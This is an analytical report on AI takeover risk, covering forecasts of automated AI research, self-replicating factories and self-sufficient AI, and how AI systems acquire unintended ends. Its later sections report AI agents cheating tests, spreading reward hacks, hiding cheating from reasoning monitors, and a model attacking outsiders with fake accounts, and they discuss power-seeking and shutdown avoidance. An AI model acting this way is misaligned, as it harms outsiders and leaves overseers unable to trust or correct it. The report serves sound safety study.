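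Critics replied that someone must first decide what to measure. Patel (2026) answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also noted that advances made for one purpose tend to spread. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also proved good at generating images. However, people remember such inventions more readily than the many that helped with only one benchmark.

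Cunningham and colleagues therefore take seriously the possibility that progress will speed up only on tasks that a computer can quickly check, which include parts of AI research. This speedup might also be brief. If training software uses half a chip's capacity, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. If training consists of two equally expensive steps and AI makes one free, training costs fall by half and then stop falling until somebody improves the other step.

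Published experiments don't yet show whether Naam or Patel is right. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems can retain useful changes they make to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. It found no study that established reliably accelerating improvement. Most of these experiments are far smaller than the work done inside the leading companies.

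### Forecasts

Forecasts of automated AI research have become bolder over the past year. In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, METR asked experts and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, about the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that this rate would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028.

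On 13 November 2026 Patel wrote that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expected AIs at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind, mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, a researcher, gave a one in three chance that month that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

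These forecasts concern different events, so their percentages are not directly comparable. For example, an AI that could build its own successor might build one only slightly better than itself. The forecasts in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November, can be compared more closely because both guests considered the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at about 20 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, put it above 50 per cent and thought that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to come in 2027.

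Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he also gives a 20 per cent chance of an explosion before 2029. The estimates are compatible because he sees two ways progress could go. Better software might get so much more out of a fixed supply of chips and data that ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this, while Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not. Otherwise, progress will depend much more on how fast people can build chips and collect data.

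## Could machines maintain and expand their own industry without people?

Erdil's later date for full automation allows time for people to build chips and collect data. Machines that could build their own chips, robots and power stations would not have to wait for people, and could keep running if people disappeared. Mathematicians and engineers have studied parts of this problem since the 1940s, starting with whether a machine can copy itself.

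### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

There seems to be a logical obstacle to a machine copying itself. The machine needs a description of itself, and because that description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes how the mathematician John von Neumann found a way round this. His machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a memory tape. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one it needs, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together until it has built a second machine with a blank tape. Then it copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on. The tape never has to describe itself, because the machine first follows it and then copies it. Von Neumann later worked out a more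 rigorous version on a grid of squares, each in one of 29 possible states, and proved that a pattern on this grid could reproduce itself.

Machines that copy themselves are logically possible, but most of the practical difficulty lies in making the parts. A robot that only puts a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot could be said to reproduce, even though somebody else has done nearly all the work. A self-sustaining industry would have to make its own parts, starting from ore.

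### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team at the University of Santa Clara in California designed a factory that would copy itself, using lunar soil as its raw material. The attraction of self-copying was speed. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that an earlier working group had considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, and estimated that a 100-ton plant that could not copy itself would take 6,000 years.

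The NASA team planned to land a "seed" of 100 tons, roughly what four Apollo missions could carry. Five robots would melt soil with focused sunlight to pave a floor, while others dug up more soil around the edge. Chemical plants would separate the soil into its elements, and other machines would cast parts, finish them with lasers and assemble them, all under a roof of solar cells. After a year of unpacking, the factory would be 120 metres across. It would then make 100 tons of its own machinery each year, enough to copy itself once.

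Freitas and Gilbreath say the team chose the 100 tons and the one year as trial values. Its separate estimates for each subsystem added up to between 63 and 146 tons, so the design was at least consistent with the chosen weight. The team called its figures crude estimates.

If each factory takes a year to build the next, there are 512 factories after ten working years, making 51,200 tons a year. By the fifteenth year they make more than a million tons a year. The team also considered a faster case, in which all the factories work together on each new one, which joins in as soon as it is finished. In that case there are over 12,000 factories after ten years. After 18 years they make about 3.7 billion tons a year, close to the team's figure for all of human industry at the time. That is about 280 times the output of the slower case at 18 years, though the yearly growth factor is only about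 2.7 instead of 2. The faster case also requires the machines to finish more than one 100-ton factory an hour by the tenth year.

### Why the last few per cent matter

Such a factory can keep growing only if it has enough closure, meaning the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can make itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) report that earlier studies of space factories, which were not meant to copy themselves, had found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", which were light but hard to make, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA team aimed for 100 per cent closure in materials, parts and energy, and Freitas and Merkle note that its design included a seven-ton chip plant. The team did not insist on complete closure in information, so people on Earth might still have directed the work.

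Suppose a factory makes 96 per cent of its inputs, by weight, and imports the other 4 per cent. If it can import at most 40 tons a year, its total inputs cannot exceed 40/0.04, or 1,000 tons a year. If its inputs start at 100 tons a year and double annually, it reaches this limit in a little over three years, however much ore and sunlight remain. In general, the limit is M/(1 − c), where M is the most the factory can import each year and c is its closure, the fraction of its inputs that it makes itself.

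Raising closure from 96 to 98 per cent doubles the limit, but gives a factory that doubles every year only one more year of growth. At 99.9 per cent the limit is 1,000 times the imports, and growth lasts about five years longer than at 96 per cent. Growth could continue only with complete closure, or with imports that grew as fast as the factory. If people vanished and the imports stopped, even the factory with 99.9 per cent closure would stop once it had used up its stocks, though the same stocks would last 40 times as long as at 96 per cent.

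The last few per cent of closure also require the most raw material. In every design Freitas and Gilbreath considered, a lunar factory could reach 90 per cent closure in materials by processing 14 kilograms of soil or less for each kilogram of product. For a factory that used all 84 elements in a list based on American industry, complete closure took 2,984 kilograms, because some of the elements are so rare on the Moon. The team reduced this to 45 kilograms, at least on paper, by designing a factory that needed only 18 elements.

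A factory's owners may have no reason to make everything it needs. The NASA team thought it might be cheaper for its factory to make 90 or 95 per cent of what it needed and import the rest from Earth. A manufacturer on Earth also gains little by making its own ball bearings when it can buy them. Commercial automation could therefore advance very far and still leave an industry that stops without people. A later plan for industry in space, which Fabbaloo's *3D Printing the Key to the Solar System* (2016) quotes, would start with machines that make little of what they need and have each generation build a more capable one.

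Nobody has found a reason why complete closure should be impossible, and the world's industries already make all their own machines with people's help. The doubt is about how small a closed industry could be, which the NASA team said was unknown. Each machine added to fill a gap has parts of its own, which may need further machines to make them. If making 100 kinds of part requires tools with 50 new kinds in them, those 50 require another 25, and so on, the total levels off at 200. With 90 new kinds per 100 it levels off at 1,000, and with 100 or more it grows without limit.

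### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, applies the same test to AI. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the physical equipment the AIs depend on, from their chips to the robots that maintain the power supply.

At first the AIs would only have to keep the power on, using robots to repair and eventually replace turbines, transformers, cooling pumps and roofs. They could run more copies of themselves by writing more efficient programs, but after a while they would run out of such improvements and need more chips. To make chips, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print extremely fine patterns using light. They would also have to construct buildings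 to house the chips and power stations to run them. Each of these steps requires its own tools and spare parts, which the robots would have to make as well.

To keep growing, the AIs would also have to invent ways to replace materials and energy sources as they ran short, live with their own pollution, and protect themselves against rare events such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this work to eventually take them far beyond present human science. AIs that could run today's industry but not change it might last for decades without meeting her definition.

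Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose an AI could run a power station through robots, but the owners still employ people and have never bought the robots. If the people died, the AI would have no way to do the work, and the power might fail before it could build robots. Cotra likes that the definition requires deployment, because she expects companies to automate AI production as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. That is plausible for AI companies and chip designers, but less so for quarries and electricity grids, which replace their equipment slowly. Production would stop if even one essential part of the supply chain still needed people.

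Cotra also proposes weaker milestones, based on how many people the AIs would still need and whether those people would have to be experts. In her conversation with Lee, she guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls towards 100,000 or 1,000, partly because AIs could more easily coerce or recruit a small group. The AIs would reach bare self-sufficiency when the number fell to zero. This would happen well before supremacy in AI production, which Planned Obsolescence describes as the point at which people would only get in the way.

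### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note they describe as rough, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect self-sufficient machines to expand their industry quickly. They expect this industrial explosion to begin later than an intelligence explosion and to be slower at first, because millions of copies of a trained AI can be running long before anyone could build a million robots. They divide the industrial explosion into three stages.

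In the first stage, AIs direct human workers, perhaps by watching through a worker's phone camera and giving advice on each task. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies a factor of two from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, three from running every firm as well as the top firms, and two from office workers moving to manual jobs. This probably counts some gains twice, since top firms do well partly because they have good workers. A tenfold rise would also need far more materials and machinery than the workers have now.

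In the second stage, robots take over the physical work, including making more robots. A network of factories would copy itself, though no single robot would. Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways. One starts with American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half the worth of its buildings and equipment. If all of that value went into new buildings and equipment, they would double in about two years. Forethought then assumes that AI management and round-the-clock work would cut the time to a year or less.

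The other estimate starts from what a robot could earn. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and got twice as much done per hour would earn $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which normally makes robots for years. To double the number of robots every five months, builders would also need a new set of factories every five months. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then shortens it to about a year by assuming that AI would do the design and management for almost nothing.

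Both estimates rely on guesses about how much AI would improve factory work. Forethought also gives its result as about a year in one place and "on the order of a few years" in another. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure from better data. The American government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest possible growth of an economy described this way. Binder applied the method to the 2017 tables, with robots in place of workers, and found that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. Today's economy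 grows far more slowly because new factories are useless without workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

This growth would not require new ideas, because a second steelworks doubles the supply of steel, whereas a second copy of a program does not make the program better. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in industry than in software. But Binder's calculation assumes that AI and robots can already do all the work, an assumption sceptics dispute. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and another two to double again.

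*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a more cautious study, supports a doubling time of about a year for robots themselves. In its scenario, robots become able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière consider an output of 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, with people still running the factories. That would mean output doubling every nine to twelve months. The scarcest part would be the reducer, a precision gearbox between a motor and a joint. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, and current production is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Robot factories that bought their reducers from outside would also have a vitamin part.

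Forethought expects the number of robots to double faster and faster as they get cheaper to make. From cost data on other industries, it estimates that the number would have to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year, the first three take three years, the next three take 18 months, and 30 take just under six years. That would turn 100,000 robots into 100 trillion, or about one for every five square metres of the Earth's surface, including the oceans. Forethought estimates that 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power that many.

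The last of those doublings would take 17 hours, which is hard to believe for anything like a present-day factory. Cost data are a poor guide to how fast production can double, because halving the price of concrete does not make it set twice as fast. Forethought acknowledges that if one kind of equipment improved more slowly than the rest, it could limit overall growth.

Its third stage, nanotechnology, is meant to get past such limits by using machines built on a molecular scale, since small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Some bacteria double their numbers in hours but may be too simple to build anything complicated. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought takes days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time for machines. But flies and rats have the advantage of eating food that other organisms have made, much as von Neumann's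 machine picked up finished parts. Duckweed is a fairer comparison because it lives on light, air, water and dissolved minerals, and it too can double in a few days, though nobody knows how to make it build factories.

### If every chip worker vanished

Lee doubts that machines will soon know enough to run the whole chain. In Cotra and Lee, he imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the equipment and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories going again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a certain fault, and much of this knowledge is tacit.

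Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AIs on this work because automating it would be profitable. If they hadn't, AIs might have become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Cotra's first reply is the stronger, because her AIs would have been running a chip factory before the people vanished, unlike Lee's newcomers, who have never worked in one. That depends on companies deploying AIs in their factories, though, and Lee is not sure chip companies would gain much from replacing their remaining staff. He suspects machines already do most of the routine work, and people are there mainly to fix things when they go wrong. Cotra answers that AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, so anything that helped build and staff new factories would be valuable. Her second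 reply has to allow for slow experiments, because an advanced chip spends months in the factory, and a mistake in an early step may not show up until long after the machines have repeated it on thousands of wafers.

Collier, their interviewer, raised a harder problem for the first reply. Companies have an obvious reason to train AIs to make chips, but less reason to train them to make the many thousands of products further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover most of these. She compares them to language models, which learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time because their training was broad. It is uncertain whether robots will gain physical skills together in the same way, because no record of physical work is as large as the written record that language models learned from.

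### Can part of an economy stand alone?

Machines would not need restaurants, schools or hospitals. *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that automated mines and factories could therefore grow by themselves, even if the rest of the economy did not grow. They would trade for the few things they could not make, such as semiconductors.

One reader objected that an economy is too closely connected to divide in this way. Almost every product depends on steel, concrete or copper wire within about three steps of its supply chain. A self-contained industry in the Australian outback would have to produce nearly all these staples at competitive prices, and would end up as large as a big country's economy.

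The post's author agreed that the independent part would be very big, but thought it would still be far smaller than today's manufacturing, which mostly serves consumers. Engineers could also design out parts that are hard for robots to handle. Robots struggle with floppy wires, for example, so some electric-car makers use rigid metal conductors, which a machine can stack and bolt. The NASA team made a similar simplification when it cut the number of elements from 84 to 18.

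The reader's objection is mainly about size and cost. Prices would not matter to machines once people were gone, and the machines could take over existing mines and factories instead of building new ones. They could get steel and copper for a long time from the scrap that people had left. But the author's suggestion of leaving semiconductors until later would not work for AI, which cannot run without them. A stock of spare chips would keep the machines running for some years, during which they would have to get a chip factory working.

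### How many people would still be needed?

Binder considers what would happen if machines could do everything except one task in 20. People who no longer had to do the other 19 could do that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Binder expects that by then someone would probably have automated the remaining tasks too. The arithmetic is the same as for closure, with human labour as the import. This is a good reason to doubt that a few tasks that are hard to automate would prevent rapid growth, but it doesn't apply to AIs that have to survive without people, because nobody would be left to do the twentieth task.

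Cotra and Lee disagree about how small that remaining workforce could become. Cotra thinks it plausible that millions of robots could sustain a sizeable AI civilisation with only thousands of people. Lee first estimates tens of millions, but later says he does not know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions. He points to work such as mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and running cable through crawl spaces. A robot might do 99 per cent of each job, but if a mine in Chile needs a person for the rest, that person has to be there.

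Lee is right that distance matters. If robots did 99 per cent of the work of a billion people, the rest would take ten million full-time workers, and more if they were scattered across sites with little for each to do. But the AIs could close the most remote sites, keep larger stocks or redesign equipment to fail less often. Neither estimate is based on a count of actual jobs.

Lee accepts that AIs could run a society through people. He imagines workers wearing cameras and earpieces and doing exactly what an AI told them. He thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse.

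### The two forecasts

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest plausible arrival of self-sufficient AI | Within 5 years | About 20 years |
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | No figure, but not plausible |
| Within 20 years | No figure | Less than 10 per cent |
| Median | Less than 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure | 10 to 20 per cent |

The forecasts are so far apart that at least one of them must be badly wrong. An older forecast, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), concluded that complete independence could take more than a century at the technology levels of the time. It doesn't help much, because it relied on language models to rate the difficulty of 21 technologies that AI would need, and those ratings reflect what the models had been trained on by 2024.

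Forecasts differ more over when a fully capable robot prototype will arrive and how many robots the AIs would need than over how fast robots could multiply. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from that prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. Starting from 50,000 robots and doubling every year, as in Forethought's first estimate, it would take 11 to 14 years to reach the same range. If the AIs needed only 5 million robots, the same yearly doubling would produce them in less than seven years.

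Cotra's forecast also assumes that AI's general intelligence will increase greatly over the decade, which would help with both the robots' skills and the missing knowledge. She thinks self-sufficiency might come first by a different route, in which very capable AIs direct laboratory work and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to become self-sufficient, and that the technology might have to resemble biology, since nobody can manufacture a hand that heals when cut. But he thinks such technology could take decades to develop.

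Lee has said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Production had already doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025, but Denain and Rivière point out that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so this growth is weaker evidence than it looks. Lee would also watch what robots cost and how easily people can repair them. Cotra would watch for improvements in robotic hands, and wants to know how much of the physical work at TSMC and in power stations machines already do. She suggested that last question as a research project, which anyone with access to the factories could begin now.

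## Why would machines have ends of their own, and why would those ends require resources?

Machines that could run their own industry would threaten people only if they used it to pursue outcomes that people did not want. Anyone who expects this has to answer two questions. The first is how machines could acquire ends that nobody intended, since AI companies build systems to do what customers ask. The second is why machines with quite different ends would compete with people for land, energy and materials, since a machine whose only end was to calculate prime numbers might do so without causing much harm.

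### How unintended ends arise

Developers can rarely write a goal directly into an AI system, so they pick something a computer can measure. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour raises that measure. For example, *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a program trained to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and rammed other boats, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

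Several different aims can earn the same reward in training, so even a perfect measure would not solve the problem. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on a game where it had to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging the obstacles skilfully. Going right had always led to the coin in training, so aiming for the right-hand end had earned the same reward as aiming for the coin.

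An agent can also take an instruction further than anyone meant. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a security exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

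Mythos 5 had described its target as part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake. The researchers replayed the situation without internet access and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every run. When asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Its bad arguments about the target all favoured continuing. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they admit that this is hard to analyse.

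The same researchers then ran eight models through 100 other simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six models in 8 per cent or fewer. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, almost never did. That may be because Anthropic had trained them better, or because they more often suspected that they were being tested. The figure for Astra is also doubtful, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

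It is unclear whether this kind of behaviour gets worse as models improve. Järviniemi and colleagues saw attacks become more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. But in a separate analysis of cheating in security tests, AISI found that every model sometimes cheated, with no clear trend by capability. It concluded that the details of training mattered a good deal.

Mythos 5 did have an end of its own in July, since AISI did not intend it to retrieve the data regardless of the harm to outsiders. But that end arose from the exercise, and there is no evidence that Mythos 5 would have kept it afterward. Severe cases also seem to be rare. After four separate incidents in other security tests, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access and found no further case as serious.

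### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up unintended behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one wrong test that every correct program would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain why if they could not finish. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents and six commercial models, though one OpenAI model accounted for four-fifths of the agents.

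When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

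Catching the cheats helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats, 59 still cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows an agent how to pass a test that no honest program can pass.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see six neighbours' work. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. Where honest agents posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12 per cent. The model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

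The habit did not last long. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

In most of these experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so they don't show how often agents would start cheating unprompted. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which nobody planted a cheat. A hundred agents worked on 71 open problems and shared their successful solutions. One agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the system that evaluated their work, and the trick spread through the shared library and later through messages. Some agents held back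 at first but adopted it under pressure from competitors, while others reported it.

### Selection among many systems

Competition could also favour ends that nobody chose, even if no individual system changed. Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection needs only variation, some way for traits to persist, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems have all three, because companies try many versions, copy the successful ones and drop the rest.

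Suppose there are 100 versions of an office agent in equal numbers, and one arranges its users' files in a way that makes it hard to replace. If that version's numbers grow 10 per cent faster each month than those of its rivals, it will make up more than half of all agents after 49 months. Its spread would look much like the work of a system that planned to spread, even though it needs no such plan and nobody designed it to entrench itself.

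Buyers also abandon agents that cause them trouble, so selection can favour obedience, but it works less well against faults that buyers cannot see. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor checked agents' reasoning for signs of cheating, and its verdict was part of the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it.

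### From a cheat to a lasting aim

In 2026, agents broke rules, harmed or tried to harm outsiders, and copied one another's tricks. But the evidence from that year does not show a machine with an aim that persists across tasks, let alone one that would take years and a lot of land to achieve. Vaid's agents, for example, cheated to pass a test and mostly stopped when the setting changed.

Bad habits learned in training might last longer than those picked up in a conversation, because training changes the model itself. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also behaved worse on unrelated tests, and sometimes attempted sabotage. Vaid's models did not change during the experiments, and Vaid calls it an open problem whether cheats that enter a training set would cause lasting misbehaviour.

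Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, suggests that groups of rogue agents may tend towards ambitious goals, based partly on a case in which a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. Hacking a company is an ambitious means, but it is weak evidence of what the agents would have pursued once their task was over, which is what matters for the reshaping threshold.

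### Different ends, similar means

The fake accounts in the July test are a small example of why unintended ends might lead a machine to seek resources. Nobody asked Mythos 5 to create accounts, and it probably didn't value them for their own sake. They helped it get the data, and they would have been just as useful for many other purposes.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources unless its designers took special care. The robot can't win games while it is off, and more computing power would help it win more of them. Omohundro called such behaviours drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes this definition in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), but thought the word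 "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. People do not have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do it because not doing it would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

Bostrom calls the idea instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek many of the same means, and he lists five: survival, keeping their present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine that calculates digits of pi will get further if it keeps running and nobody changes its goal to counting grains of sand. Better methods of calculation, faster chips and more electricity would also help it. A machine built to restore coral reefs would benefit from the same five means.

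Such machines would come into conflict with people over resources, because people need electricity and land too. This is why Price could define the problem by control of the environment without saying what the machines' ends would be.

Even a modest goal can be unsafe. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to count them again and again, because each count would make it slightly more certain that it had succeeded. It would stop only if its goals gave it a reason to avoid more counting or to do something else instead.

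Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent would not seek these means. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An agent without easy ways to gather resources may do better to work directly on its task. Rivals of similar strength complicate matters further, in ways that Bostrom said nobody fully understood.

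### Why keeping options open usually pays

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a small example that contains the main idea, an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door lets it choose any of three outcomes, A, B or C, while the right door leads only to D.

Suppose we know nothing about the agent's goals, and represent this by drawing the values of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution. If there are no ties, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are behind the left door, so an agent that always chooses the best outcome for its goals will go left 75 per cent of the time. With 99 outcomes on the left and one on the right, it would go left 99 per cent of the time.

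The theorem does not depend on any particular distribution. Any four different values can be assigned to A, B, C and D in 24 ways, and the highest value falls on the left in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a broad class of decision problems. Roughly, if the possibilities that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, plus others, then most ways of assigning values favour the action with more possibilities. If D stands for being switched off, the agent has a reason to avoid it under most goals.

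Impatience weakens the effect. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcomes on the left take longer to reach, so the agent counts them at a fraction *g* of their value. The chance that the agent prefers the left door is 0.75 × *g*. If the delay reduces the value by a tenth, the chance is 67.5 per cent, and if it reduces the value by a third, the chance is 50 per cent. An agent that cares mostly about the next few minutes therefore has much less reason to keep its options open than one that cares about the next few decades.

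In the theorem, "power" means having many outcomes within reach. To conclude that a machine would seek energy and land, we must also assume that having them keeps more outcomes within reach. That assumption is plausible for an agent acting in the physical world, but it is an empirical claim that no theorem can prove.

### Gallow's objections

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that people often confuse what would be useful to have with what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time and he would probably fail. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources on the way to the shop. Thorstad makes the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

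People sometimes reply that a superintelligent agent could get resources so easily that it would take them anyway. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent does not want, so nobody can say that the downsides of getting resources are small without assuming something about the agent's goals. An agent that calculates pi, for example, might not want to spend even a second on anything else.

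Gallow then asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one looks like a bid for power. With three or more actions, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and a bias towards actions that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources.

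The example of the doors helps to reconcile this with the theorem. If chance rather than the agent picked the outcome behind the left door, that door would be worth the average of three random values, and the right door would be worth one random value. For a symmetrical distribution, each door would be better half the time. The left door's whole advantage therefore comes from the choice the agent gets to make later.

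That advantage shrinks if the outcomes of the later options are uncertain. Suppose each of the three options on the left is a lottery among ten different outcomes, and the values of outcomes follow a bell curve. Every lottery then has a middling value, and the agent goes left about 60 per cent of the time instead of 75. If the right has two certain outcomes instead of one, the agent goes left only about 37 per cent of the time, even though the left still has more options. Gallow admits in *Instrumental Convergence?* to having no idea whether more choices or greater certainty would matter more in a given case.

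One reply to Gallow is that resources, such as spare power stations, often give an agent more options later and also make its present plans less likely to fail. Bostrom's paperclip maker uses its resources entirely to reduce uncertainty. Gallow replies that some convergent means could increase uncertainty. For example, an agent that made itself more intelligent would not know what it would choose afterwards.

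Gallow's result also assumes that how much an agent likes one outcome is unrelated to how much it likes another. Under most goals that anyone can describe, these preferences are related. An agent that likes a world with a million digits of pi will probably like one with two million even more, and computing power helps with both. The more closely an agent's preferences are related in this way, the stronger the case that it would want resources. The case is weaker for goals about how something is done, such as calculating by hand.

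Even the argument about preserving goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without preserving its goals. An agent that did want power might also not want it above everything else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

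### Are trained goals like random ones?

An AI system's goals come from its training rather than a random draw. Models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to be helpful and to respect limits. If that training leads 95 systems in 100 to value D (stopping when told) most, the left door is best only 5 per cent of the time, even though it has three outcomes behind it. The figure of 75 per cent reflects our ignorance of an agent's goals, so it is not a forecast for a system whose training we know something about.

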